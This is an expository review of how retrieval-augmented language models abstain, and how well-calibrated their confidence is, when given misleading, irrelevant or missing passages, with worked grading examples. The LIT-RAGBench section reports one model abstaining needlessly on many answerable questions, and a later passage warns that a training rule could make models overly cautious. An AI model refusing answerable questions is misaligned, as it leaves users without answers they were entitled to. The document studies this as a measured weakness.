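A false passage is harder for a model to ignore than an irrelevant one because it does answer the question. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on over 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. They changed the answers in the supporting text by amounts from slight to absurd. The models gave up a correct answer for the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when their confidence in their own answer was low. All six models are now old, so the 60% figure may not apply to newer ones.

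*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026) tests whether a model abstains, whereas *ClashEval* measured whether a model changes its answer. Its benchmark, GRAB-RAG, takes 500 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The paper tests three small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Each GRAB-RAG prompt contains five passages. In the supportive condition, all five help to answer the question. In the degraded condition, two are replaced by passages without the answer, and in the missing condition, all five are. The misleading condition has one altered passage and four without the answer. Only 532 of the 1,000 questions allowed a clean alteration, and these were easier than the rest, so the comparison of missing with misleading evidence uses only those 532. The model should abstain in both the missing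 and misleading conditions. In the misleading condition, even a correct answer from memory counts as a failure, but only 4.3% of the answers in that condition were correct.

The paper compares five ways of getting a model to abstain. It calls an abstention "needless" if the model was given supportive passages and the question is one it got right under the second policy. By definition, the second policy has no needless abstentions.

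| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Also abstain if they lack the information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Also reason about this before answering | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the closed-book answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

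When the evidence was missing, no model given the explicit instruction to abstain answered more than 1% of the questions. When the passage was misleading, models given the same instruction answered between 13.6% (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions) of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct.

Instructing the model to check whether it has enough information fails when a passage is false, because the false passage still supplies enough information to answer the question. The misprinted award list counts as sufficient context for the same reason. Reasoning step by step about whether the passages are sufficient doesn't help much, because the model correctly concludes that they are without checking whether they are true.

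The last two policies compare the passages with the model's memory. The models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly closed-book, so these policies often rejected a good passage because it disagreed with a wrong memory. As a diagnostic, the paper replaced Llama's closed-book answers on Natural Questions with the reference answers. Needless abstentions under the last policy fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while answers to misleading passages stayed at about 7%. A working system has no reference answers, but the result suggests that a second, independent source would be a better check than the model's own memory.

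When given misleading passages, the models abstained more often on HotpotQA (81.7%) than on Natural Questions (52.4%). This may be because HotpotQA questions link several facts, so changing one can create a visible inconsistency.

GRAB-RAG reports a high ECE, between 0.60 and 0.95, for missing and misleading evidence, but this isn't comparable with an ECE for answers alone. The paper counts a correct abstention as a success, and a model that abstains usually reports low confidence, so correct abstentions can produce a high ECE. A model that always abstained, correctly and with a confidence of zero, would score 0.95, because the formula uses the midpoint of each bin (here 0.05).

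### Search agents in a simulated web

A model that searches can try again when the first page is useless, so tests with fixed passages may underrate it. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search tool with a program that writes a new document for every query. The program can make the document false or irrelevant, or keep the facts correct but attribute them to a disreputable website. The paper tests twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose hard questions require long searches. Each system was allowed up to 100 searches per question.

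When every document was relevant but false, the systems still answered 34% of the HotpotQA questions correctly on average, but only 0.3% of those from BrowseComp-Plus. The difference comes from how many questions the systems could answer from memory. When Rousseau and colleagues ran them without a search tool, gpt-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting got 66% of the HotpotQA questions right, compared with 60% when it was given false documents. No system got more than 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions right without search.

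A system that gets 80% of HotpotQA questions right with search may have needed search for only a small share of them. Some of the questions ask the model to choose between two things, which makes guessing easy. Search-R1, an open model trained to search, got 73% of these comparison questions right without searching, but only 21% of the rest. Rousseau and colleagues recommend always running the no-search baseline when using HotpotQA to test search.

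The systems didn't always abstain when they failed to find the answer. With only false documents, they answered 41% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions wrongly, compared with 30% when the documents were irrelevant. Search-R1 never abstained, and its wrong answers across both sets rose from 19.5% with good documents to 89.5% with false ones. The abstention rate of gpt-5-mini on its low setting, however, rose from 14% to 45%.

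An evaluator who wants one number for each condition could use the reliability-aware score from *DeepStress*. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − ρ for an abstention, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that are true, relevant and from a credible-looking source. The score for abstaining therefore rises as the documents get worse, from 0 when all are good to 1 when none is. But it also counts running out of searches as an abstention. In the worst conditions, gpt-5-mini on its high setting scored 0.96, mainly because it used up all 100 searches on about two-thirds of the questions, which would have left a user with no answer after a long wait.

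Search-R1 got 80% right when the sources looked reliable and 79% when every page came from a site known for misinformation. gpt-5-mini on its high setting fell from 63% to 33%, mostly because it kept searching until it ran out of attempts. Ignoring the sources helped Search-R1 because the pages were accurate, but it would probably ignore the sources of false pages too.

The simulation is simpler than the web because each search returns a single document. The documents meant to be true also weren't always true. In a check of 50 documents, 13 of 69 human ratings of supposedly true documents were "not factual". Such errors would lower scores in the good condition and make the damage from false documents look smaller.

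### Questions that memory can't answer

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to write questions about things that don't exist. *LIT-RAGBench* uses questions about invented companies, products and people, so every correct answer has to come from the passages. It has 54 answerable questions, each in Japanese and English. Removing the helpful passages from any of these makes a question on which the model should abstain. Six more questions have contradictory or incomplete passages.

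Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the highest rate of correct abstention, at 95.0% of the unanswerable questions in Japanese and 96.7% in English. But it also abstained needlessly on 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% in English. Averaged over both languages, this was the highest rate of needless abstention among the fifteen models tested, although two small or medium-sized open models had higher rates in Japanese. GPT-5 abstained on 90.0% of the unanswerable questions in Japanese and 93.3% in English, but on only 3.7% and 9.3% of the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked Claude first without measuring its needless abstentions.

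Each of the 54 questions counts for almost two percentage points. Claude's rates correspond to 8 needless abstentions in Japanese and 20 in English. This is a large gap for the same questions, and it could come from the language or the translation. Some abstentions also had more to do with the passages than with caution. When a long table was split into pieces and shuffled, nearly all the models failed to read it and many abstained.

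Invented facts make the effect of the passages easy to see, but they can't be used to study the main problem that Zhou and colleagues found, in which a model abandons a correct answer it would have given without the passages, because the model never learned the invented facts.

### Why retrieval sometimes raises abstention and sometimes lowers it

Joren and colleagues reported that retrieved text made models abstain less, while Zhou and colleagues found that ten irrelevant passages made Qwen abstain far more. The most obvious explanation is that between 44% and 77% of the texts Joren and colleagues used were sufficient to answer the question, whereas none of the ten irrelevant passages contained the answer.

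GRAB-RAG allows a test of this explanation within a single model. These are Phi's abstention rates with prompts that invited it to abstain:

| Passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 95% |
| Supportive | 44% | 37% |
| Misleading | 57% | 86% |
| Missing | 99% | 100% |

Adding passages lowered abstention when one of them offered an answer, true or false, and raised it when none did. The misleading and missing rates cover only the questions that allowed a clean alteration, so small differences between rows mean little. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen, whose abstention rate rose from 2.7% to 36.3% with ten irrelevant passages and fell to zero with one helpful passage.

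Whether a small model answers probably depends on whether the passage contains something that looks like an answer. Being on the right topic doesn't seem to be enough, because the irrelevant passages in both studies ranked highly in a search for the question. This may also be why Joren and colleagues saw so many wrong answers with insufficient text. Their texts came from real searches and often contained part of the answer or a plausible candidate, while GRAB-RAG's missing condition removes the answer completely.

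Prompt wording has a smaller effect. In GRAB-RAG, adding the instruction to abstain lowered the answer rate with supportive passages by 12 percentage points. With missing evidence, it lowered Phi's answer rate on Natural Questions from 26.7% to 1.0%. Llama and Qwen already answered fewer than 4% of the questions without the instruction, perhaps because the prompt told them to use only the passages and the required output format listed "abstain" as an option. The prompts were the same in the missing and misleading conditions, so wording can't explain the difference between them. It could explain part of the difference between studies, especially for the larger models that Joren and colleagues tested with an open-book prompt that didn't mention abstaining.

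The closed-book starting point matters as well, for arithmetic reasons. Let *A* be the closed-book abstention rate, *u* the share of closed-book answers that the passages turn into abstentions, and *v* the share of closed-book abstentions that they turn into answers. Then

$$\text{change in abstention} = (1-A)\,u - A\,v$$

Suppose *u* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.5. A model that abstains on 3% of questions closed-book will abstain on about 21% with passages, and a model that starts at 80% will fall to 44%. A study of the first model would report that retrieval makes models more cautious, and a study of the second would report the opposite, even though the passages have the same effect on each kind of question in both models. Qwen's abstention rate started at 2.7% and could hardly fall, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's started at 100% in the tests by Joren and colleagues and could not rise.

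The starting abstention rate still can't be the whole explanation. Qwen's rate rose or fell from the same 2.7% depending on the passages, and Phi's rose or fell from 95% on HotpotQA. The content of the passages is the best-supported explanation, because both studies changed the passages while keeping the model and the questions the same.

An evaluator can separate these effects for a particular system by running every text condition with two prompts, one that invites abstention and one that doesn't, and running the closed-book test with matching versions of both. Reporting *u* and *v* for each combination of text and prompt would show whether the text made the model abstain on questions it had answered closed-book or attempt questions it had abstained on. The overall abstention rate can't distinguish these two changes.

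## Measuring confidence with and without retrieved text

A user may rely on a model's confidence to decide whether to check its answer. Good evidence should raise that confidence, but false or irrelevant retrieved text can raise it too. To compare closed-book and open-book calibration, an evaluator needs a measure of confidence that means the same thing in both runs. The evaluator also needs to look separately at the questions on which retrieval failed, because the model's confidence can be badly calibrated on those questions even when its average calibration looks good.

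### Three ways to obtain confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a prompt that asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. An evaluator can get this stated confidence from any model, including one available only through a company's interface, and can use the same wording with and without retrieved text. But a model that has just read an official-looking list of award recipients may give a probability of 0.95 even if it took the name from the wrong row.

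The second way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang take their geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they have more tokens:

$$\text{token confidence} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose "Michio Sugeno" consists of three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Their product is 0.43, and the token confidence, their geometric mean, is 0.75. Token confidence measures how likely the model is to write the name at that point in the text, not how likely the name is to be right. If a retrieved passage contains the name, the model can copy it, so each token becomes easier to predict. A list that includes "John Hopfield" by misprint could therefore raise the score for that name, just as a correct list raises the score for "Michio Sugeno".

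The third way is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Suppose that, in 20 closed-book attempts, a model answers "Hopfield" eight times, "Sugeno" five times and various other names seven times. The most common answer has an agreement of only 0.40, which suggests it may be wrong. If the evaluator then supplies the misprinted list, the model might copy "Hopfield" 19 times out of 20, raising agreement to 0.95. Agreement is useful in closed-book tests because a model that lacks a fact often makes up a different answer each time. When every attempt starts from the same passage, much of that variation disappears, whether or not the passage is true.

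The GRAB-RAG results make this risk plausible, since models repeated the planted name in 63% of the answers they gave after reading a misleading passage. But that figure covers many different questions, so it doesn't directly measure how often repeated attempts at one question would agree. An evaluator can test this by comparing agreement when every attempt uses the same passage with agreement when each attempt uses a different one. If one of five sources has the misprint, the answers based on different sources should disagree, unless the other sources copied the misprint.

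*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called P(True), in which a model judges its own answer and the evaluator reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues also found that a model's predicted probability of knowing an answer rose when they supplied relevant source text. Such a rise is appropriate when the text contains the answer. The harder problem is whether confidence stays low when the text doesn't contain the answer or contains a false one.

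### The same answer under different prompts

An open-book prompt usually differs from a closed-book one in its instructions as well as its passages, and the instructions alone can change token confidence a lot. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They held each model's answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and measured the answer's token confidence after different prompts. These included the bare question and the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The figures are averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

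| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The answers were identical, so the rise from 0.149 to 0.732 can't reflect a change in accuracy. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. ECE barely reflects this difference because the underconfidence and overconfidence happened to be about equally large.

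AUROC did change, so the prompt also altered how the scores ranked the answers. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of token confidence after the bare question but lower than that of token confidence after the original prompt. Which measure a study would prefer therefore depends on which of these prompts it used.

Most of the shift in the comparison with stated confidence came from telling the model to give only a short answer. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. A likely reason is that, after a bare question, the model is more likely to begin a full sentence, so a name on its own is an improbable reply even if the model can answer correctly.

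Kim and Kang show that an evaluator can't attribute a rise in token confidence to the evidence if the instructions changed too. They didn't test retrieved passages, so their results don't show how far a passage would move the scores. The closed-book and open-book runs should use the same request for an answer and a confidence. Measuring the token confidence of the closed-book answer again after the open-book prompt also helps. If the token confidence of "Michio Sugeno" rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the prompt contains five irrelevant passages, the passages have changed the score without supporting the answer.

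A confidence threshold chosen in one setting may also fail in the other. Suppose a company lets its closed-book system give any answer with a token confidence above 0.5, and then adds search. If the new prompt generally raises confidence scores, the system will give many answers it previously withheld, including wrong ones. The company would have to choose a new threshold using graded open-book answers.

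Stated confidence has similar problems. Kim and Kang supplied models with answers and asked only for a probability. On average, the models assigned the reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They assigned both answers equal confidence in 46% of the pairs and favored the wrong answer in 22%. The experiment didn't use retrieved passages, but a passage also gives the model an answer it didn't produce, so stated confidence may be a weak check on what the passage contains.

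A model's confidence in a correct answer also depends on how the answer is written. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with several accepted forms for each answer, models gave the dataset's main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed. The main form was also much closer to how the models usually wrote the answer. In an open-book run, a model may copy an unfamiliar form of a name from a passage, which could lower its confidence even though the answer is still correct.

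### Unrelated text can raise stated confidence

Adding text unrelated to the question can also raise confidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from the written reasoning that the model Qwen3-32B had produced for mathematics problems. They asked the model how confident it was in the unfinished solution, with and without unrelated material before the problem. The material was either text from Shakespeare's plays or an earlier exchange about another problem.

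| Unrelated material | Share of solutions given the highest confidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% |
| Earlier exchange | 78.4% |

The reasoning was the same in all four conditions, so it was no more likely to be sound in the condition where the model gave it the highest score 90.4% of the time. The pattern also held for reasoning that the model had written with Shakespeare in the prompt. The model gave the highest score to 41.2% of this reasoning when Rodionov and colleagues removed the plays, and to 85.4% when they included 16,000 tokens of them.

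The model also checked its work less. When it continued the unfinished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens 46% of the time with the long unrelated text and 21% of the time without it. In a separate test of five newer models on olympiad problems, the unrelated text lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. The confidence figures come from one model and the accuracy figures from others, but together they suggest that a longer prompt can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

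The effect could be smaller or larger in an open-book test, because retrieved passages are less obviously irrelevant than Shakespeare and looking up a fact differs from solving a mathematics problem. An evaluator can measure it by adding a third run that pairs the closed-book question with about as much unrelated text as the open-book prompt contains. If average confidence is 0.60 closed-book, 0.72 with unrelated text and 0.85 with retrieved passages, about half of the rise may have nothing to do with evidence.

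### What the average hides

Suppose an open-book system answers 100 questions and states a confidence of 0.95 every time. Retrieval finds good evidence for 90 of the questions and none for the other 10.

| Evidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 88 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| None | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

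All the answers have the same confidence, so they share one bin, where slight underconfidence on the 90 questions cancels part of the overconfidence on the ten. The resulting ECE of 0.05 suggests good calibration, even though a user whose question is among the ten receives an answer marked 95% certain that has a 20% chance of being right. If the evaluator calculates the gap in each group first and then takes the weighted average of their sizes, the result doubles to 0.10, which is still far below the gap of 0.75 on the ten questions.

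The overall figure also depends on how often retrieval fails. If the system moves to a harder subject, where it finds evidence for only half of the questions, and nothing else changes, its accuracy falls to 59% and the overall gap rises from 0.05 to 0.36. The model's calibration within each group stays the same, and a reader could not have predicted the rise from the original overall figure alone.

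Suppose instead that the system stated its average accuracy for each kind of evidence as its confidence, 0.98 with good evidence and 0.20 without. Its AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.89, because most of the wrong answers would now have the lower score. In this example, knowing whether retrieval worked helps far more than any uniform correction to the stated 0.95.

Reports should therefore give calibration results by evidence quality as well as overall, using the labels for sufficiency and truth described earlier. For each group, they should include the number of questions, average confidence and accuracy, with a confidence interval if the group is small. Two correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of about 3% to 56%, so the gap of 0.75 in the example is imprecise. If the true accuracy were 56%, the gap would still be 0.39.

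In *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of agents that search the web, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered only about 53% of questions correctly when it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%. That figure doesn't distinguish between cases where the agent failed to find the right page and cases where it found the page but misread it. Sorting the same answers by whether the agent had opened a page containing the correct answer would show which kind of failure accounted for the overconfidence.

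### Correct, irrelevant and false passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how the kind of passage affects stated confidence. They first tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method. ECE was much lower on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no and a guess is right about half the time.

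To find out why, they supplied a correct passage, either alone or with two others. The added passages, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were on the right topic but lacked the answer, had nothing to do with the question, or supported a false answer. Some further tests left out the correct passage. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four question sets. The ranges cover different positions for the correct passage.

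| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Correct and two on the topic | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Correct and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Correct and two false | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| On the topic only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| False only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

The false passages did by far the most damage. On the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues plotted average confidence, adding false passages to the correct one made the models choose wrong answers more often but left their confidence about the same, even though the passages contradicted each other. This was a severe test because the models saw two false passages and only one correct one. A single false passage among several correct ones might do less harm.

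ECE was also higher when the correct passage came first (0.525) than when it came last (0.445), and AUROC was lower. This is another reason to randomise the order of passages, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests with real retrieval.

The results for irrelevant passages are less clear. Adding them to the correct passage raised Llama's ECE from 0.093 to about 0.163. But the ECE of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, rose only from 0.108 to between 0.116 and 0.124. The 95% margin of error is about 0.035 on each of the three larger question sets, so the second rise could easily be due to chance. Discrimination fell in both models, and the reasoning model's AUROC dropped from 0.653 to around 0.6.

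Llama distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones best when every passage was irrelevant, with an AUROC of 0.738, but its ECE was nearly three times as high as with the correct passage alone. The AUROC may have been higher because the model had to answer from memory, and its confidence reflected which facts it remembered. With a correct passage, it made fewer errors, but the remaining ones may have been harder for it to detect. An evaluator who reported only one of the two scores would rate the model's confidence with irrelevant passages as either the best or among the worst of all the conditions.

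These tests compare open-book conditions with each other, so they don't show whether adding retrieval makes a model's calibration better or worse. That requires a closed-book run, which Zhou and colleagues included. In their results, irrelevant passages improved or worsened Brier scores depending on the measure of confidence.

The grading rule may also hide some errors. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so "Michio Sugeno or John Hopfield" passes. Such answers are especially likely when passages conflict, so an evaluator who repeats the test should use a grader that rejects them.

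### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers instead of a single number. An uncertain model needs a larger set to be reasonably sure of including the right answer. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare models with and without retrieval on multiple-choice questions.

The method first needs a group of questions with known answers. For each one, the evaluator records the probability *p* that the model gives to the right option and calculates a score of 1 − *p*. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. For each new question, the set then contains every option *c* for which

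$$1 - p(c) \le 0.85$$

or, equivalently, every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the Rosenblatt question has four options and the model gives Sugeno 0.70, Hopfield 0.20 and the others 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains Sugeno and Hopfield. If retrieved text raises Sugeno to 0.96, the set contains only Sugeno.

As long as the new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. Papers call this share "coverage" too, but it is unrelated to how many questions a system answers. *URAG* averages the set sizes from this scoring rule and a second one, which adds up the options' probabilities from most to least likely.

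Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight sets of questions, first without retrieval and then with several retrieval methods. The table gives the results without retrieval and with the simplest method, which searches once and places the documents before the question.

| Questions | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of code changes | 21 → 76% | 4.64 → 2.46 |
| Scientific claims | 45 → 70% | 2.59 → 1.94 |
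| Claims in conversations | 47 → 72% | 2.55 → 2.05 |
| General facts | 55 → 68% | 2.61 → 2.29 |
| Health claims | 45 → 54% | 2.62 → 2.65 |
| Mathematics | 34 → 40% | 3.48 → 3.54 |
| News summaries | 36 → 37% | 2.94 → 2.77 |
| Short Python programs | 88 → 86% | 1.66 → 1.69 |

Large gains in accuracy came with smaller prediction sets. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found a similar pattern in an older closed-book test, where questions with smaller sets generally had higher accuracy. However, the sets for scientific claims look slightly better than they should. With retrieval, they contained the right answer only 86% of the time, below the 90% target, and sets can be smaller when they miss the target.

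On health claims, accuracy rose by nine percentage points but the sets didn't shrink. There were only three options (supported, refuted, or not enough information), so an average set of 2.65 excluded very little. With retrieval, the model correctly answered 88% of the questions it had got right without retrieval, but only 27% of those it had got wrong. The average set sizes for the two groups were almost the same, at 2.59 and 2.69, so a user would have had little warning that the second group was so unreliable.

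Irrelevant documents could also undo the benefit of retrieval. Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten found by each search. For the descriptions of code changes, accuracy with the simplest method fell from 76% to 22%, about the same as without retrieval. For the Python programs, which the model could mostly answer from memory, accuracy fell by only one point. The 54-point drop is much too large to attribute to chance, even with only 82 test questions about code changes.

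How a system combines its documents also affects its confidence. One method, REPLUG, runs the model separately on each document and averages the probabilities. On general facts it was about as accurate as the simplest method (67% compared with 68%), but its sets were much larger on average (3.72 compared with 2.29). Averaging preserves disagreement between documents, and can spread probability over wrong options when most of the documents are useless. A higher uncertainty score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the evidence was worse.

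The 90% guarantee is also an average. In the example of 100 questions, the sets could contain the right answer for 86 of the 90 questions with good evidence and only four of the ten without, and still reach 90% overall. An evaluator can set a separate threshold for each kind of evidence if the system can identify the kind before it answers. If retrieval later gets worse, the evaluator has to set the thresholds again, because the new questions no longer resemble the old ones.

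The multiple-choice format limits how far these results apply to ordinary answers. The options include names the model might not have produced on its own, and it can't make up a different one. The method also uses token probabilities, so the prompt's wording may affect set sizes, as it affected the scores in Kim and Kang's experiment.

### Teaching a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues also tried to make stated confidence more reliable by writing three rules for the model. It should use what it knows from training if the passages contradict each other, ignore irrelevant passages, and use its own knowledge if no passage is helpful.

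Liu and colleagues first put the rules in the prompt, then trained models to follow them, using HotpotQA questions paired with correct, irrelevant and false passages. Each model wrote 16 responses per question, judging every passage before giving an answer and its confidence in that answer. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or ignored the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score, which left 1,945 training examples for each model.

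The table compares the results when models received three passages of mixed quality. The figures are averages over the four models and four question sets, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Three attempts, averaging the confidence of the most common answer | 0.395 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.442 | 0.54 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 |
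| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Training with passage judgments and rules | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Asking three times made almost no difference, and P(True) did worse than asking for a probability. For Llama, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.434, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones.

Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, produced about half of the improvement in ECE. But it also slightly lowered AUROC, so the models' confidence was closer to their accuracy on average but slightly less useful for identifying wrong answers. Only the full training improved both scores. Training on the same answers and confidence without the passage judgments didn't help, which suggests that the models benefited from learning to assess the evidence first.

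The paper describes the full improvement as 10.9%, meaning that ECE fell by 0.109, or about 27% of its starting value. With real passages from one of the two search methods, average ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.300, a relative reduction of 39%, so the training also helped with passages that Gemini had not written.

One test question was about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. Llama received a correct passage naming Rigel VII and two false ones naming other planets. With the ordinary prompt, it chose one of the false planets and gave a confidence of 80%. After training, it identified the conflict between the passages and gave a confidence of 10%. The lower figure gives the user reason to distrust the answer, but the user still can't tell from it which planet is right.

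The rule for contradictory passages could also make a model too cautious. If a reliable page names Sugeno and an unreliable one names Hopfield, a model that relies on its own weak memory will state low confidence even when it could have worked out which page to trust. An open-book system with good sources would then lose some of the benefit of retrieval.

After the training, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points for three of the four models but fell by about five for Llama, which also had the largest improvement in ECE. All four models still had an average ECE above 0.25 on the main test, a level that Liu and colleagues describe as unsatisfactory.

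## Checking long answers and their citations

The question about the Rosenblatt award has one answer to grade, but a request for a biography can produce forty statements, some true and some false. To grade a long answer, an evaluator splits it into single claims, looks for evidence on each, and calculates the share that the evidence doesn't support. If the answer cites sources, the evaluator can also check whether they exist and whether they support the claims. Open-book and closed-book results are harder to compare for long answers than for short ones, because search changes what the model writes and the grader usually searches too.

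### Grading one claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. They didn't grade whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For each answer,

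$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{claims the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

A model's FActScore is the average over the answers it gave, leaving out abstentions.

Here is a short answer to grade by hand, adapted from an example that Min and colleagues use, with one error added:

> Mary I was queen of England and Ireland from July 1553. Her parents were Henry VIII and his second wife, Catherine of Aragon. Her half-brother Edward VI became king in 1547, and Mary had to live with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate.

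| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary I was queen of England | Supported |
| Mary I was queen of Ireland | Supported |
| Her reign began in July 1553 | Supported |
| Her father was Henry VIII | Supported |
| Her mother was Catherine of Aragon | Supported |
| Catherine was Henry's second wife | Unsupported (she was his first) |
| Edward VI was Mary's half-brother | Supported |
| Edward became king in 1547 | Supported |
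| Mary was declared illegitimate | Supported |
| She felt humiliated by this | Debatable |

The score is 80% (8/10) if the debatable claim counts as unsupported and 89% (8/9) if the grader drops it. The score also depends on how the grader splits the answer into claims. A grader who kept "queen of England and Ireland" as one claim and the whole second sentence as another would get 71% (5/7). The same program, with the same instructions, should therefore split both the open-book and closed-book answers.

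FActScore gives every claim equal weight and doesn't penalise omissions. The original paragraph about Mary could score close to 100% even though it never explains how she regained her place in the succession, which a reader would want to know.

SAFE, the automatic grader released with the LongFact prompts in 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites them to make sense on their own, so that "her half-brother" becomes "Mary I's half-brother". For each claim, it writes a search query and reads the results, repeating this up to five times before deciding whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues point out in *HALLUHARD* (2026) that the search service returns only snippets of pages. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows.

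LongFact's own score, F1@K, also rewards answers for containing more supported claims, up to a chosen number *K*. If *S* claims are supported and *P* is the supported share,

$$R = \min(S/K,\,1), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With *K* = 100, an answer with 36 of its 40 claims supported scores 0.51, while one with all ten of its claims supported scores 0.18. *FactAlign* (2024) used this score to test trained models. Following SAFE, it added a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt, though few users ask for that.

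### When the grader searches too

A grader can also be closed-book or open-book. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT grade claims, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the FActScore each method produced.

| System that wrote the biographies | Human graders | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
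| PerplexityAI, with search | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Working from memory, the grader ranked the only system with search last. It presumably accepted many false claims because they sounded plausible, and the closed-book systems made more such claims. With access to Wikipedia, it ranked the three systems correctly.

A grader that reads the web has the opposite bias and favours a model that has read the same pages. Suppose the misprinted award list is the top search result. A model with search on copies "John Hopfield" from it, and the grader finds the same list and marks the claim as supported. If the model correctly answers "Michio Sugeno" with search off, the grader marks the claim as unsupported. Min and colleagues note that PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. An evaluator can estimate this bias by regrading a sample of claims without the pages the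 model opened and counting how many verdicts change.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the model uses more sources than the grader. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Seven were unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have if it were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Some of those seven claims may have been true and come from another site.

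*FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search and compared the results. The correlation between the two graders' counts was 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones, which matter more for an error rate. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that they found the same number of errors, since one could consistently find twice as many.

Grading with current web pages also penalizes closed-book answers that are out of date because a fact changed after the model's training ended. *HalluLens* argues that these errors shouldn't count as hallucinations. The answers are still false, but counting them as hallucinations makes search look better at preventing invented claims than it is. Evaluators can label claims about later events and report them separately.

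### Fewer claims or safer ones

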